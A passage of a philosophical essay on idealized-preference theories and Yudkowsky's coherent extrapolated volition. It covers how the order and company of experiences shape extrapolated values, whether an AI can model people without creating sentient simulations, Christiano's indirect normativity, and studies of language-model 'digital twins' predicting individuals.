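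A designer could avoid this circularity by fixing the standards in advance, perhaps as a list including health, long life and close relationships. With that list, Nora would get her friend and Fred would not get heroin. But the designer would have supplied much of the answer that the procedure was supposed to find. Yudkowsky objected to programmers defining wisdom and kindness for everyone, which he called "taking over the world by proxy".

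Another approach is to have someone else watch the trial. Joe Carlsmith, in *On the limits of idealized values*, imagines copies of a person supervising another copy who explores something that could lead it badly astray. The supervisors never take heroin, so it can't corrupt their judgment. They would hear that both heroin and friendship are wonderful, but they could also see what else had changed. The copy of Nora who has a friend might still enjoy crosswords and keep her promises, while the copy of Fred who takes heroin might have stopped calling his daughter. This evidence is useful, but losses like Fred's would also count against a convert who gave up his career and old friends because he had discovered something true.

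### Why should any conditions count as better?

The philosopher David Enoch raised a more basic problem in "Why Idealize?" (2005). As Sobel explains it, Enoch starts from our reason for keeping a watch in good repair. We charge the battery because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows, and a working watch is more likely to show it correctly. If the watch's reading *made* it that time, every reading would be right, and we would have no reason to charge the battery.

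Enoch thinks the same applies to theories on which a person's desires make things good for them. If Nora's desires determine what is good for her, it is unclear why the desires she would have after making a friend should count for more than those she has now, or those she would have on heroin. The natural answer, that making a friend would help her see more clearly what is good for her, assumes that something was already good for her regardless of what she wanted.

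The challenge is a problem for anyone who thinks that nothing is good for Nora apart from what she would want under the right conditions, because they still have to say what makes those conditions right. For someone who thinks friendship is good whether or not anyone wants it, idealizing Nora is like charging the battery, so the challenge is not a problem.

One reply to Enoch is that idealized desires give more plausible results. He answers that this isn't enough to support a theory, since people could invent many theories that fit the same results. Another reply is that people ordinarily trust their desires more after imagining their options fully. Enoch thinks they do so because they believe, perhaps mistakenly, in values that exist independently of their desires. He concedes that his challenge is weaker against philosophers who admit that ordinary thinking about value is confused and offer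 an improved replacement. This is a large concession because, as Sobel points out, Lewis, Brandt and Railton all presented their theories this way.

*Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006) gives another reason to idealize. If whatever a person now approves of is right for them, they can never be mistaken about morality, and moral progress is impossible. Similarly, Nora could not be wrong about friendship if her present opinion settled the matter. This is a good reason to want some kind of idealization, but it doesn't help us choose one. A theory that deferred to people on heroin would also allow Nora to be mistaken, since she has never appreciated heroin.

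Some philosophers compare value to color. Even if being red consists in looking red to people, we can specify that we mean people with normal vision in daylight, so a property can depend on some of our responses without depending on all of them. But people mostly agree about which light is good for judging paint, while they disagree about whether prayer or psilocybin helps a person judge a life.

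Sobel himself replies that idealization does aim at existing facts, but these are facts about what the options would be like, which need not include facts about what is good. His example is a careful test of someone's favorite ice cream. The testers clean the taster's palate between flavors, make sure the taster is equally hungry for each, and vary the order. The test can be double-blind, so nobody has to know the right answer in advance. Sobel adds that a desire based on a false picture of something is, in a sense, not a desire for that thing. When Nora turns down a friend, for example, she is turning down the dull and expensive acquaintance she has imagined.

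This is a good answer to why we should idealize at all, and it explains why experience matters. It doesn't exclude heroin, however, because the user has an accurate idea of what he wants. Sobel could say that craving is like the taste of toothpaste, which the testers remove before they ask for an opinion. But it could also be like hunger, which they leave in place because people judge food better with some appetite. Nora's affection for her friend raises the same question. If the AI removed it before asking her about friendship, she might say that she preferred crosswords. To decide what to remove, the AI needs to know which feelings help a person appreciate an experience and which get in the way, and an accurate impression of the experience doesn't settle that.

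Enoch also argued that actual desires have a better claim than idealized ones to determine a person's good, because that good should not be alien to the person. Sobel replies that people rarely feel alienated from what they would want if they were better informed. For instance, travelers happily ask locals to recommend restaurants. Enoch was not persuaded, as the title of his *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook* suggests.

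Carlsmith doubts that idealization can provide a single authoritative standard of value. On the view he favors, people can choose how much authority to give different processes and hypothetical versions of themselves. Nora could therefore decide to trust the version of herself with a friend and ignore the one on heroin, without having to show that the first is better placed to judge. An AI that followed this approach would have to ask her which versions she trusts before she had ever had a friend.

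## A sheltered and a worldly upbringing: order and company

Even if an AI knew which versions of Nora to listen to, it would still have to decide the order of her experiences. A year of friendship might affect her differently if it came before a year alone on an island rather than after. Sobel claims that living one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias. This was a problem for an advisor who had lived every possible life, but it also applies to someone who has lived only two.

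Sobel used Amish life as an example. The Amish are Christian communities in North America that live largely apart from the rest of society and do without cars and television. Suppose Ruth grows up in an Amish family in Ohio, moves to Chicago at 20 and stays until she is 40. In a second version, she grows up in Chicago and joins the Amish at 20. At 40, both versions of Ruth have spent 20 years among the Amish and 20 in Chicago, and a short list of their experiences would look the same.

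But the experiences would differ. An evening by lamplight is ordinary to the Ruth who grew up Amish, while the Ruth from Chicago notices that she doesn't have her phone and may find this either a hardship or a great relief. The Amish-born Ruth can't feel that relief, because she has never had a phone. Chicago differs for them too, since one Ruth learned to ride a bicycle there and the other first saw an escalator there. Campbell mentions in passing that people can compare their first and second viewings of the same film. On the second viewing, they already know how it ends.

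Some of the difference comes from age, since nobody can have a childhood at 30. But some of it arises because a sheltered life consists partly in not knowing much about other lives, so it can't come after a worldly one. Ruth can be sheltered and then worldly, but if she starts in Chicago, the Amish life she gets later is a different one, which she has chosen over something else. If two lives both require ignorance of all others, she can't have both in either order.

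The Amish themselves care about the order in which their children experience Amish life and the outside world. In the early 1970s, Amish parents in Wisconsin went to court over a law that kept children in school until 16. They objected to their children being exposed to the outside world in their early teens, before their faith was settled, and the Supreme Court ruled in their favor. Amish teenagers often get more freedom later, before they decide whether to be baptized. Most choose baptism, while very few people who grew up elsewhere join. This suggests that the life people have first strongly influences which life they choose, although Amish people who leave can lose their families, and outsiders who join have to learn a dialect of German.

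### A year in a monastery and a year in a city

A small model shows how order can change what a person wants. Let *w* be the weight that Fred puts on a quiet life, from 0 to 1. He prefers a quiet life if *w* is above 0.5 and a busy one if it is below. He starts at exactly 0.5. A year in a monastery moves him halfway to 1, and a year in a city moves him halfway to 0:

monastery: *w* becomes (*w* + 1) / 2

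city: *w* becomes *w* / 2

The two possible orders give:

monastery first: 0.5 → 0.75 → 0.375

city first: 0.5 → 0.25 → 0.625

Fred ends up preferring whichever life he tried last, wherever he starts between 0 and 1. If he started at 0.9, for example, trying the monastery and then the city would still leave him at 0.475, with a slight preference for the city.

Having more of the same experiences wouldn't settle Fred's values. If he alternated between a year in the monastery and a year in the city for decades, he would end each monastery year at about 0.67 and each city year at about 0.33. A procedure that repeats its steps until his values stop changing would never finish.

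The later experience has more influence in this model because each year moves Fred the same fraction of the way toward its own extreme. People may instead become harder to change as they gain experience. The table keeps the first year's effect the same and varies the second's.

| How far the second year moves Fred | Monastery first | City first | Life he prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway | 0.375 | 0.625 | The one he tried last |
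| A third of the way | 0.5 | 0.5 | Neither |
| A quarter of the way | 0.5625 | 0.4375 | The one he tried first |

The bottom row resembles an upbringing more closely than the top row, which is more like a holiday. Order makes no difference in the middle row because Fred's starting point, the monastery and the city each supply a third of his final weight. There is no obvious reason for a real person's psychology to have this balance.

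Fred's experiences might also affect him in a different way, by giving him evidence. Suppose he wants to know whether a quiet life would suit him, and thinks the odds are even, or 1 to 1. A *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable an observation would be if the answer were yes than if it were no. In the monastery he sleeps well, which has a ratio of 3. In the city he makes friends easily, which has a ratio of 1/2. To update his odds, he multiplies them by each ratio in turn:

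monastery first: 1 × 3 × 1/2 = 1.5

city first: 1 × 1/2 × 3 = 1.5

In either order, Fred makes the same two observations and ends up 60 percent confident that a quiet life would suit him. Ruth's case suggests that real people often would not make the same observations in both orders. After a year of near silence, Fred might be awkward company and make no friends in the city. If that had no bearing on whether a quiet life would suit him, its ratio would be 1 and his odds would stay at 3, which is 75 percent confidence. He would then end up with a different confidence in each order because he had different evidence, even though he reasoned perfectly in both.

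Changes in values can also *commute*, which means that they give the same result in either order. If the monastery always added 0.1 to Fred's weight and the city always subtracted 0.2, he would finish at 0.4 whichever came first. Fred's values are therefore independent of order only if his experiences give him the same evidence in any order or change him in ways that commute. Even when order affects his values, it may not affect his choice. If the city moved him only a tenth of the way to 0, he would end at 0.675 or 0.725, and would prefer a quiet life either way.

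crazy88 and a co-author distinguish an *idealized* agent, who simply has certain features, such as unlimited speed of thought, from an *extrapolated* agent, who results from changing the original person by some process. CEV uses extrapolation, so it has to follow some path. We could define an idealized Fred without saying how he became like that, but the definition would still have to specify more than which experiences he has had, because the Fred at 0.375 and the Fred at 0.625 have both spent a year in each place.

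### Order effects in experiments

Researchers have measured order effects on moral judgment, usually with pairs of written scenarios. In one pair, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one scenario, someone can flip a switch that sends it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the other, the only way to stop it is to push a man off a footbridge into its path. People usually approve of flipping the switch more than of pushing the man. But those who read about the push first tend to judge flipping the switch more harshly, and are more likely to rate the two acts the same.

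The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested whether expertise protects people from order effects. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), they gave pairs of scenarios to professional philosophers and two comparison groups. The order of the scenarios affected all three groups' judgments by similar amounts. It also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards, such as the principle that harming someone as a means is worse than harming them as a side effect.

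In a 2015 follow-up study, Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to think of other ways to describe the case. This did not reduce the effect of order. The effect was also no smaller among people who said they already had a stable opinion or were experts on the issue. These results count against the hope that "thought faster" will remove the effects of order, although the wait was much shorter than the extra week of thinking in Yudkowsky's example.

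These experiments change the order of descriptions, not of lived experiences. Reading about a footbridge takes a minute and may have no effect by the next day, whereas 20 years in Chicago would change Ruth's friends, skills and memories. The order of lived experiences could therefore matter much more. But it could also matter less, since people who live somewhere for years have time to revise their first impressions. The survey of colostomy patients fits the pattern in which the latest experience counts most, because former patients valued life with a colostomy less than current patients did. But nobody in that survey had started life with a colostomy, so it didn't test the order of lived experiences either.

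One of Campbell's examples combines a description with a lived event. Jackie thinks she is happily married, but her husband has been having an affair with her sister for years. She sees a film about a woman in the same position and decides that the woman's life is pitiable. The same afternoon, she comes home and finds her husband and sister together. Campbell suggests that Jackie might now judge her own life less harshly than the woman's, because she notices friendships and projects she had undervalued.

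If Jackie had discovered the affair before she saw the film, she would presumably have judged the woman in it more kindly. It is hard to say which order would give the better judgment. Campbell asks, without answering, whether her first judgment was impartial or merely cold, and whether her later one is more sensitive or distorted by her defenses.

### Five ways to deal with order

An AI could try to remove the effects of order by testing every possible sequence. But the number of sequences grows quickly, from two for two experiences to 3,628,800 for ten. If each experience lasted a year, the AI would have to work through more than 36 million years of Fred's life to test all the sequences of ten.

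**Erasing memory between experiences.** If Fred forgot the monastery before he went to the city, he could approach the city without comparing the two. This is the amnesia model again, but forgetting alone is not enough. A man may forget a burglary and still feel uneasy alone in his house. If Fred forgets the monastery but his weight stays at 0.75, the city will still move it to 0.375. The AI would also have to undo the change in what he cares about by returning his weight to 0.5 each time.

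The AI would then have one Fred at 0.75 and another at 0.25, and neither could compare the two lives. Restoring the memories at the end would let them affect one another again. Campbell imagines an advisor who remembers two lives that are identical until the final year, when she discovers her husband's infidelity in only one of them. She can't help knowing that she was deluded in the happier life. Erasing memories would also prevent Fred from having experiences that build on earlier ones. If he forgot each piano lesson before the next, he would never find out what it is like to play well.

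Averaging the results of the two orders, 0.375 and 0.625, gives 0.5, which is where Fred started. Two years of experience would leave the AI knowing no more about which life he should have than it did at the beginning. The exact match depends on his starting point, since a Fred who began at 0.8 would average 0.575. With ten experiences, the AI could get a good estimate of the average from a few thousand randomly chosen orders, without trying them all.

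More seriously, the average may not describe anyone. Each version of Fred has a clear preference, but averaging them yields indifference. In *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (1995), Loeb notes that linking a person's good to their motivations helps explain why they would take an interest in it. Fred has less reason to care about an average that matches none of his possible selves' motivations. Averaging would also give the same weight to sensible orders and absurd ones, such as retiring before starting a first job.

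Keeping only the verdicts common to all orders would give no answer about whether Fred should have a quiet life, but it might still give useful answers to other questions. For example, both versions of Fred may want to live near his daughter and avoid being locked into one way of life forever. This fits Yudkowsky's rule that the AI should need less agreement to prevent something than to make something specific happen.

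If the AI required unanimity, a single order out of 3,628,800 could block a verdict, and the AI would have to check them all to rule out an exception. It could instead accept any verdict that 95 percent of orders support, but someone would have to choose that threshold. Agreement among the orders could also result from which experiences are on the list. Suppose the list contains nine years in monasteries and one in a city. On the original model, Fred would prefer a quiet life in the nine out of ten orders that don't end with the city.

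Fred might be more willing to accept the result if he chose each experience himself, but his choices would depend on the values he already had. Suppose he always chooses the life he currently prefers. If he starts at 0.51, he will go to the monastery, come out at 0.755, choose the monastery again, and continue until he wants almost nothing else. If he starts at 0.49, the same will happen with the city. A difference of 0.02 at the start would then determine which life he ends up wanting, and he would never try the other.

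A more curious Fred might switch places every time he chose. He would at least know both lives, but he would again swing between 0.33 and 0.67, so the result would depend on when the AI stopped and asked him.

The experiences could follow the order of normal human development, in which children learn to talk before they go to school and most people make friends before they get a job. Yudkowsky's talk of growing up suggests roughly this order. It would rule out the absurd sequences. It would also leave fewer orders to consider, because the experiences Fred has already had would stay in place.

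But normal development is no guide to whether a 40-year-old Fred should try the monastery or the city next. It also gives no basis for choosing between Ruth's two childhoods, since each is normal where it happens. If the AI started every person from their actual upbringing, it might mostly confirm the values they got from their surroundings.

For an AI that has to act, keeping the common verdicts seems the least harmful of these approaches. It decides fewer questions than the others, but Fred can answer the rest himself and change his mind after living with his answers. It is not much help to a philosopher who wants to define Fred's good, because the questions it leaves open may be the ones the definition was supposed to answer.

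### Growing up farther together

The example so far has ignored the influence of the people Fred meets in the monastery and the city. Yudkowsky included "had grown up farther together" in CEV to avoid this. He said the AI should not extrapolate the person you would become if you made your decisions "alone in a padded cell". One reason is accuracy, since people predictably spend much of their lives dealing with other people. He also wanted the extrapolation to include "memetic and social forces contributing to niceness". *Memetic* forces are the ideas and habits that people pick up from one another.

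It is reasonable to hope that company makes people nicer. A man who thinks prisoners have an easy life may change his mind when a former prisoner describes prison life to him. Alone in a padded cell, he could hold that opinion for 50 years because no one would object to it. But groups also produce feuds and cults, and people sometimes become crueler to win their friends' approval.

Yudkowsky's two reasons can therefore conflict. An accurate extrapolation would include the feuds, while one designed to make people nicer might leave them out. He allows some social influences to be left out if people's extrapolated wishes are against including them. But people may disagree about which ones to exclude. Ruth's Amish parents might want to exclude most of what she would hear in Chicago, and her friends in Chicago might want to exclude some of what she heard at home.

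#### Who grows up with whom?

Nobody can grow up with all of humanity. Someone who met a new person every waking hour for 50 years, sleeping eight hours a night, would meet about 292,000 people, or roughly one in every 27,000 people alive. So the AI has to decide who meets whom, and Yudkowsky gives no rule for this in his explanation of the clause.

The most obvious rule is to let people meet those they would have met anyway. Ruth would then grow up farther with her Amish neighbors, and a New York banker with other New Yorkers. Each might become wiser by local standards without learning much about the other's life. If the AI mixed people at random instead, Ruth would meet the banker, but there would be no Amish community left for her to grow up in, because the community depends on its members spending most of their time with one another.

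A compromise would be to let communities develop separately for a time and then bring their members together, similar to how the Amish give older teenagers more freedom. The AI would still have to decide how long to wait, which is what the Wisconsin parents and the state disagreed about.

#### Learning from another member's experience

People in a group could each need fewer experiences of their own. A member who has been to prison or lived in a monastery can tell the others about it. Like a prospective parent who asks existing parents, the others would learn how those lives turned out, but not everything about what they were like. They could also ask follow-up questions, which they can't do with a survey. For example, Fred might ask about daily life in the monastery and learn that the monk found the other monks unbearable but had no trouble getting up early.

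Other ways of combining people's wishes make less use of this. Crazy88 and his co-author mention Tarleton's 2010 variant of CEV, in which the AI first extrapolates each person's preferences by correcting their facts and letting them reflect. The extrapolated people negotiate over what the AI should do only after that is complete. If the monk and Fred first meet at the negotiation, the monk can offer Fred something in return for his vote, but it is too late for him to influence what Fred wants.

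But if each person finishes reflecting alone, a persuasive member can't talk the others out of correct views. It seems best for people to share their experiences without pressing one another to agree. This is hard to arrange because people who describe an experience, such as being in prison, usually also have opinions about it.

#### Does company make order matter less?

Sometimes it does. Suppose Ruth and Fred both start at 0.5. Ruth spends a year in the monastery and moves to 0.75, while Fred spends the year in the city and moves to 0.25. They then talk, and each adopts the average of their two weights, 0.5. The next year they swap places, then talk and average again. Both end at 0.5 regardless of who went to the monastery first, because they had opposite experiences at the same time and their conversations canceled the effect of order.

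Company could also help by making people nicer, as Yudkowsky hoped. He gives the example of someone who can't decide between Detroit and Salt Lake City but would predictably move to Australia if they were nicer. In the same way, people who had their experiences in different orders might still end up wanting the same thing. But he notes that extrapolating someone's wish to be better can also make the result less predictable, because uncertainty about what kind of person to become may make them unsure about hundreds of other decisions.

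Conversations also come in some order. Suppose Ada puts a weight of 0.9 on a quiet life, Ben 0.5 and Cleo 0.1. When two of them talk, they both adopt their average:

| Order of conversations | Ada | Ben | Cleo | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada and Ben, then Ben and Cleo | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 | City |
| Ben and Cleo, then Ada and Ben | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | Quiet life |

The same three people have the same two conversations, but the majority changes with the order. If they all kept talking to one another, they would all approach 0.5 and the order would stop mattering. This depends on their having equal influence. If Ada never changed her mind, she would eventually bring the others to 0.9.

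Experimental evidence suggests that people's influence on each other can make outcomes less predictable. Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts (2006) let 14,341 people listen to songs by little-known bands and download the ones they liked. Some participants could see how often earlier participants in their own group had downloaded each song. These groups started out the same, but different songs became popular in each. One song came first in one group and 40th out of 48 in another. People may hold their moral views more firmly than their opinions about unfamiliar songs, but they also discuss moral views far more often.

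Conversation can't help much if everyone has had the same experiences in the same order. Suppose Ruth and Fred go to the monastery together, then to the city together. They both end at 0.375, and talking changes nothing because they already agree. If they had gone to the city first, they would have agreed just as firmly on 0.625. Something similar could happen in a society where everyone finishes school before having a job, or leaves home before caring for an aging parent. Under CEV, an AI would act where people's wishes cohere, and it would find complete agreement in either case. To discover that what people agreed on depended on the order, it would have to extrapolate the same people again along a path none of them had taken.

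## A simulated life: can experience be modeled without creating someone who has it?

An AI would have to extrapolate the same people along more than one path to find out whether their agreement depends on the order of their experiences. Suppose it builds a model of Fred and runs it through ten years as a monk, with early rising, cold chapels and quarrels with other monks. If the model is detailed enough to include what those years are like, running it may create something that feels cold and lonely. With a less detailed model, the AI may miss what the ten years would have taught him.

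In the first case, the AI has made someone live in a monastery for ten years to answer a question about Fred, and it may then switch them off. If each of 8 billion people had a parliament of 100 selves, there would be 800 billion selves, nearly seven times the number of people ever born, by a common estimate of 117 billion.

### Predicting people without creating them

In the fifth question at the end of his 2004 essay, Yudkowsky considers what happens if an AI can't model people without simulating them in so much detail that the simulations become people. He begins his answer by noting that he can imagine people, at least roughly, without creating them. A woman can likewise predict that her brother will hate his birthday present without creating another person. Yudkowsky adds that nobody could predict people perfectly anyway, since random quantum events would make the simulated person and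 the real one diverge. The AI only needs to find features of the outcome that it can predict with fairly high confidence.

He concedes that a ban on sentient simulations may limit how well the AI can predict individuals, but he thinks humanity as a whole might still be predictable enough. For example, the AI might be 99 percent confident that between 78 and 82 percent of people would agree with some proposition under a perfect extrapolation. This might be enough for "emergency first aid", and for designing the AI's successor, until people could vote directly.

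Statistics partly supports this. Suppose each person independently has an 80 percent chance of agreeing. An AI that predicts that a given person will agree will be wrong one time in five. But in a group of 2,700 such people, there is about a 99 percent chance that between 78 and 82 percent will agree, because individual differences mostly cancel out.

Errors that point the same way do not cancel out when averaged. Healthy people greatly underestimated how good a dialysis patient's mood would be, and a coarse model with the same error would repeat it for everyone. Averaging over 8 billion people would then give a very precise but wrong answer. Experiential knowledge is particularly vulnerable to this, because a model too coarse to capture what an experience teaches would miss it for everyone who had the experience.

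Yudkowsky also worried that the ban might bias the results or even prevent the extrapolation from starting. For example, the AI might need people's considered answer about what counts as a sentient simulation before it knew which simulations it could run, but it might have to run some of those simulations to get that answer. He had no solution and told readers to ask him again in a year.

### A test that may err in only one direction

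In *Nonperson Predicates*, Yudkowsky explains how an AI could create people by accident. An AI trying to understand the humans around it would look for the models that best predict their behavior, including what they say about their feelings. The most accurate model may be a detailed simulation. If someone asked a good enough model of Yudkowsky who it was, it would output his name and a report of having experiences, for much the same reason that he says these things. The AI might also end 999,999 lives if it tested a million detailed models of Fred and kept only the best one.

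Yudkowsky proposed that the AI check each model with a *nonperson predicate* before running it. The test must return 1 for every person and may return either 0 or 1 for anything else, so 0 means "definitely not a person" and 1 means "possibly a person". For example, a test might return 0 for any program that stores fewer than 1,000 numbers, on the assumption that no person could be that simple.

| Program | Is it a person? | Test result | What the AI does |
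|---|---|---|---|
| The average of 400 monks' ratings | No | 0 | Uses it |
| A detailed weather model | No | 1 | Does without it, unnecessarily |
| A model of every neuron in Fred's brain | Possibly | 1 | Does without it |

The test is allowed to be wrong about the weather model. It would fail only if a person could fit into fewer than 1,000 numbers, because it would then return 0 for that person.

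*Can't Unbirth a Child*, an essay on whether to build sentient AIs, gives a reason for being this strict. People who build something nonsentient can always make it sentient later, but they cannot undo having created someone. If the AI wrongly rejects a harmless model of Fred, it loses some accuracy, but it can still run the model once it knows more.

An AI could use several of these tests, and a 0 from any one would be enough to clear a model. Yudkowsky hoped a quick test would clear most of the models an AI needs, leaving finer tests for models of people. The hard part is finding a test that clears a *useful* model of Fred. A test that returned 1 for everything would never clear a person, but it would also stop the AI from even calculating an average. Yudkowsky said he had no test much better than this.

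Making the model abstract, for instance by representing Fred's loneliness as a number from 0 to 10, may not avoid the problem. Yudkowsky argues that a part of a model marked "abstract" is still there in the computation, and that the whole system may still be sentient. He is right that the label doesn't show otherwise, though it is hard to believe that a single number could be lonely. It is harder to judge a model with, say, a million interacting numbers for Fred's memories, moods and hopes.

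The designers also cannot easily leave the question to the AI. As a reply in the comments on the post points out, the AI would have to come to understand consciousness without ever simulating anything conscious.

### Wetness without water

Even if the AI can predict Fred's experiences safely, it still has to judge how much they matter. If it used Fred's present values, as Yudkowsky proposed in 2013, it would need something that cared about how lonely Fred would be without being lonely itself. Yudkowsky said he still had no good idea how to build such a thing. He compared this to trying to "accurately model things getting wet without modeling any water".

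In one sense, it is easy to model an experience without creating someone who has it. A weather forecaster can use a computer to predict that rain will soak a picnic without the computer getting wet. But the forecaster already knows what being wet is like and why people at a picnic dislike it. The AI could record Fred's loneliness as −7 and use that number in its decisions, but it would need a basis for the number. For loneliness in a monastery, it could use ratings from real monks. If nobody has had the experience, the task is harder because the AI would have to work out the number from a model of the experience.

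Current language models already produce numbers of this kind. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks (2026) tested models' predictions of how the outcomes of gambling and stock trading would feel. When asked how good or bad it would feel to win or lose £20, the models readily gave ratings. These ratings show how a model translates outcomes into the language of feelings, which it presumably learned from people who had won and lost money. Marks notes that they are not evidence that the models feel anything.

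### What theories of consciousness imply

Whether the detailed model of Fred would feel cold depends on what consciousness is. According to *functionalism*, a mental state is defined by its causes and effects. Pain, for example, is whatever typically results from injury and leads to wincing, worry and attempts to make it stop. On this view, a simulation that reproduced all the relevant processes in Fred's brain would have his experiences, even though it ran on silicon.

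Functionalists disagree about which processes are relevant. Most would not count a table listing Fred's answer to every possible question as a mind, even though its answers would all be right. Functionalism therefore allows for a model that predicts Fred without being anyone. But nobody could fill in the table's entry for "What was your tenth year like?" without some other way of finding out what Fred would say.

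The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's *integrated information theory*, by contrast, implies that the simulated Fred has no experiences if he runs on a conventional computer, even if every simulated neuron fires at the right moment. On this theory, consciousness depends on how much the physical parts of a system affect one another as a whole, beyond what they do separately. In a conventional computer, each component interacts directly with only a few others, and the wiring is the same whatever program is running. The same simulation on a machine physically wired like a brain might be conscious.

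Suppose that after ten simulated years in a monastery, Fred reports that the silence became bearable in the third year and that he now dreads losing it. If functionalism is true, he knows what those years were like as a real monk does. His report is then ordinary testimony, and the AI obtained it by putting someone through those ten years.

If integrated information theory is true and the computer is a conventional one, nobody experienced the simulated life. The report would still use the same words, because the simulation follows the processes that would have led the real Fred to say them. Similarly, an astronomer's computed picture of an eclipse in 2150 can be accurate although nobody has seen that eclipse. The report would be excellent evidence of what Fred would say if he had experiential knowledge, even though it would not come from anyone who had it.

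Under either theory, an AI that only needs to estimate what the real Fred would want could therefore rely on the report. The choice of theory matters more if the simulated Fred must know what monastic life is like, perhaps because a procedure gives authority only to someone who "knew more". Conee's account requires having the experience, so a simulated Fred without experiences would not qualify. He might qualify on Lewis's account, since he could predict his own choices as well as any monk. But a defender of integrated information theory could reply that the simulated Fred only seems to remember and imagine the monastery.

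The AI cannot settle the matter by asking the simulated Fred, because he would insist that he was cold whichever theory is true. Both theories have consequences that many people find hard to accept. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson showed that integrated information theory implies that some large, simple grids of logic gates would be more conscious than people. The philosopher Ned Block objected that, under functionalism, the population of China might have a mind if its members passed messages as neurons do.

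This uncertainty favors caution. Suppose the AI thinks there is only a 10 percent chance that its detailed simulations are people. If it runs 800 billion of them, the expected number of people it creates is 80 billion. If it refuses to run them and they would have felt nothing, it loses some accuracy.

### A target defined by a hypothetical person

A definition can refer to a simulated person without anyone running the simulation. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, used this idea to give an AI a precisely specified goal. *Indirect normativity* is Bostrom's term for giving an AI a way to find out what to value instead of a list of values. In outline, Christiano's proposal has four steps:

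1. Record data from a person's brain, and define the person mathematically as the model that best explains the data.
2. Define an imaginary environment in which this person has a computer of unlimited power.
3. Let the person reflect for as long as they need, build whatever they find useful, and finally decide on a way to score outcomes.
4. Tell the AI to aim for the highest score.

The AI does not have to carry out the first three steps. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a blog post about the proposal, compares the result to the number of primes below an enormous number, which is definite even though nobody could count them all. Similarly, an AI might infer, without simulating centuries of thought, that almost anyone would conclude that torture is bad.

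However, a precise definition does not guarantee that the AI can work out even the obvious parts. A commenter on *formalizing value extrapolation*, Christiano's summary of the proposal on LessWrong, imagined giving the AI only a short scrambled code computed from the brain data. The definition could still identify the person as whoever's data produced the code, but an AI that could not unscramble the code would have no idea what that person thought about torture. The reply was that the AI could borrow other people's understanding of human beings or ask them. That seems reasonable for torture, but less useful for finding out whether the person would come to love a monastery. For that, the AI might use a detailed model of the person, and that model might itself be a person.

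In the same discussion, Christiano expected his imaginary person to begin by making their surroundings extremely pleasant. They might also create a community to work with, using copies of themselves, copies of other people, or people reconstructed from simulations of worlds like Earth. With an unlimited computer, they could have a great many experiences, such as living as a monk, a sailor or a parent, and then repeat them in a different order.

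But nothing in the definition requires them to. Someone like Nora could spend 500 years in a comfortable study with her crosswords and never make a friend. The person would also choose each experience using the values they already had. In the earlier model, choosing this way kept Fred in whichever life he preferred at the start. One commenter worried that building one's own surroundings might change a person as much as an untested psychedelic drug, and also suggested that the person might create an attractive companion and put off the problem indefinitely.

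The imaginary person would face the same dilemma as the AI. To learn about ordinary lives by recreating Earth, they might have to recreate its wars and famines, and one commenter argued that no moral person would do that. Christiano noted that the person would soon realize they were in a hypothetical situation, which might change their view of whether people in hypothetical situations matter. If they decided that such people did not matter, they could start a war to learn about it.

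Building the model even requires choosing which bodily sensations to give it. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* reports that its author is less charitable when hungry, which is a reason to leave hunger out. But people's capacity to suffer, including from hunger, helps them care about others. Perhaps the model should get hungry but make no decisions until it has eaten. The author expects the model's conclusions to depend heavily on choices like this, especially after hundreds of years of reflection.

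Christiano claimed only that the proposal was the first precise goal he knew of that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences. He did not consider it an adequate way to control an AI.

### How well present models predict individuals

Nobody can yet simulate a human brain, but researchers have built much cruder models of individuals by giving a language model information about someone and asking it to answer as that person would. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their life stories and their views on society. The participants also answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, twice, two weeks apart. The revised version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model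 from Anthropic, to predict the first set of answers.

| Basis for the prediction | Correct survey answers |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.0% |
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Demographic facts, such as age and race | 60.4% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and the person's other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

People gave a different answer when asked again about a fifth of the time, so a model that matched the last row would be about as accurate as could be expected. Using the interview and survey answers together closed two-thirds of the gap between predicting the most common answer for everyone and matching people's own consistency. A smaller language model that was also trained on other participants' answers to the same questions reached 75.2 percent.

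The models did worse at predicting how people would act. The richer information did not help in five economic games played for real money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, predictions based on the interview and survey were off by an average of 0.29, while predicting the group's average choice for everyone was off by 0.28. People's own choices two weeks later differed from their original ones by 0.21. The simulated people also tended to act more like calculating, self-interested players than the real people did.

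Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested models of individuals on a much wider range of new questions. They used the dataset described in *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, 2025), for which 2,058 Americans spent an average of 2.42 hours answering 500 questions. They gave each person's answers to a language model to create a "digital twin". They then invited the people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as how willing someone was to share a particular article, and put the same questions to the twins.

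The twins did poorly. Their accuracy was 0.748, where 1 would mean matching every answer exactly and random answers scored 0.629. A model given only 14 demographic facts scored 0.746, so hundreds of answers about someone's personality, abilities and preferences added almost nothing to accuracy. The twins were somewhat better than the demographic models at predicting which people would give higher answers, with an average correlation of 0.20 compared with 0.15. Peng and colleagues compare a correlation of 0.20 to that between height and intelligence.

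The newer model may explain some of the difference between the two studies, but the questions probably matter too. Someone who talks about their life for two hours reveals a lot about their religion and politics. Park and colleagues found that the interviews directly contained the answers to about one in ten of the scored survey questions, and information the model could reason from for about four in ten more. An interview is less likely to reveal how someone will react to an article they have never seen. This matters for extrapolation because life in a monastery would be even less familiar to Fred than a new article.

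### How well present models predict populations

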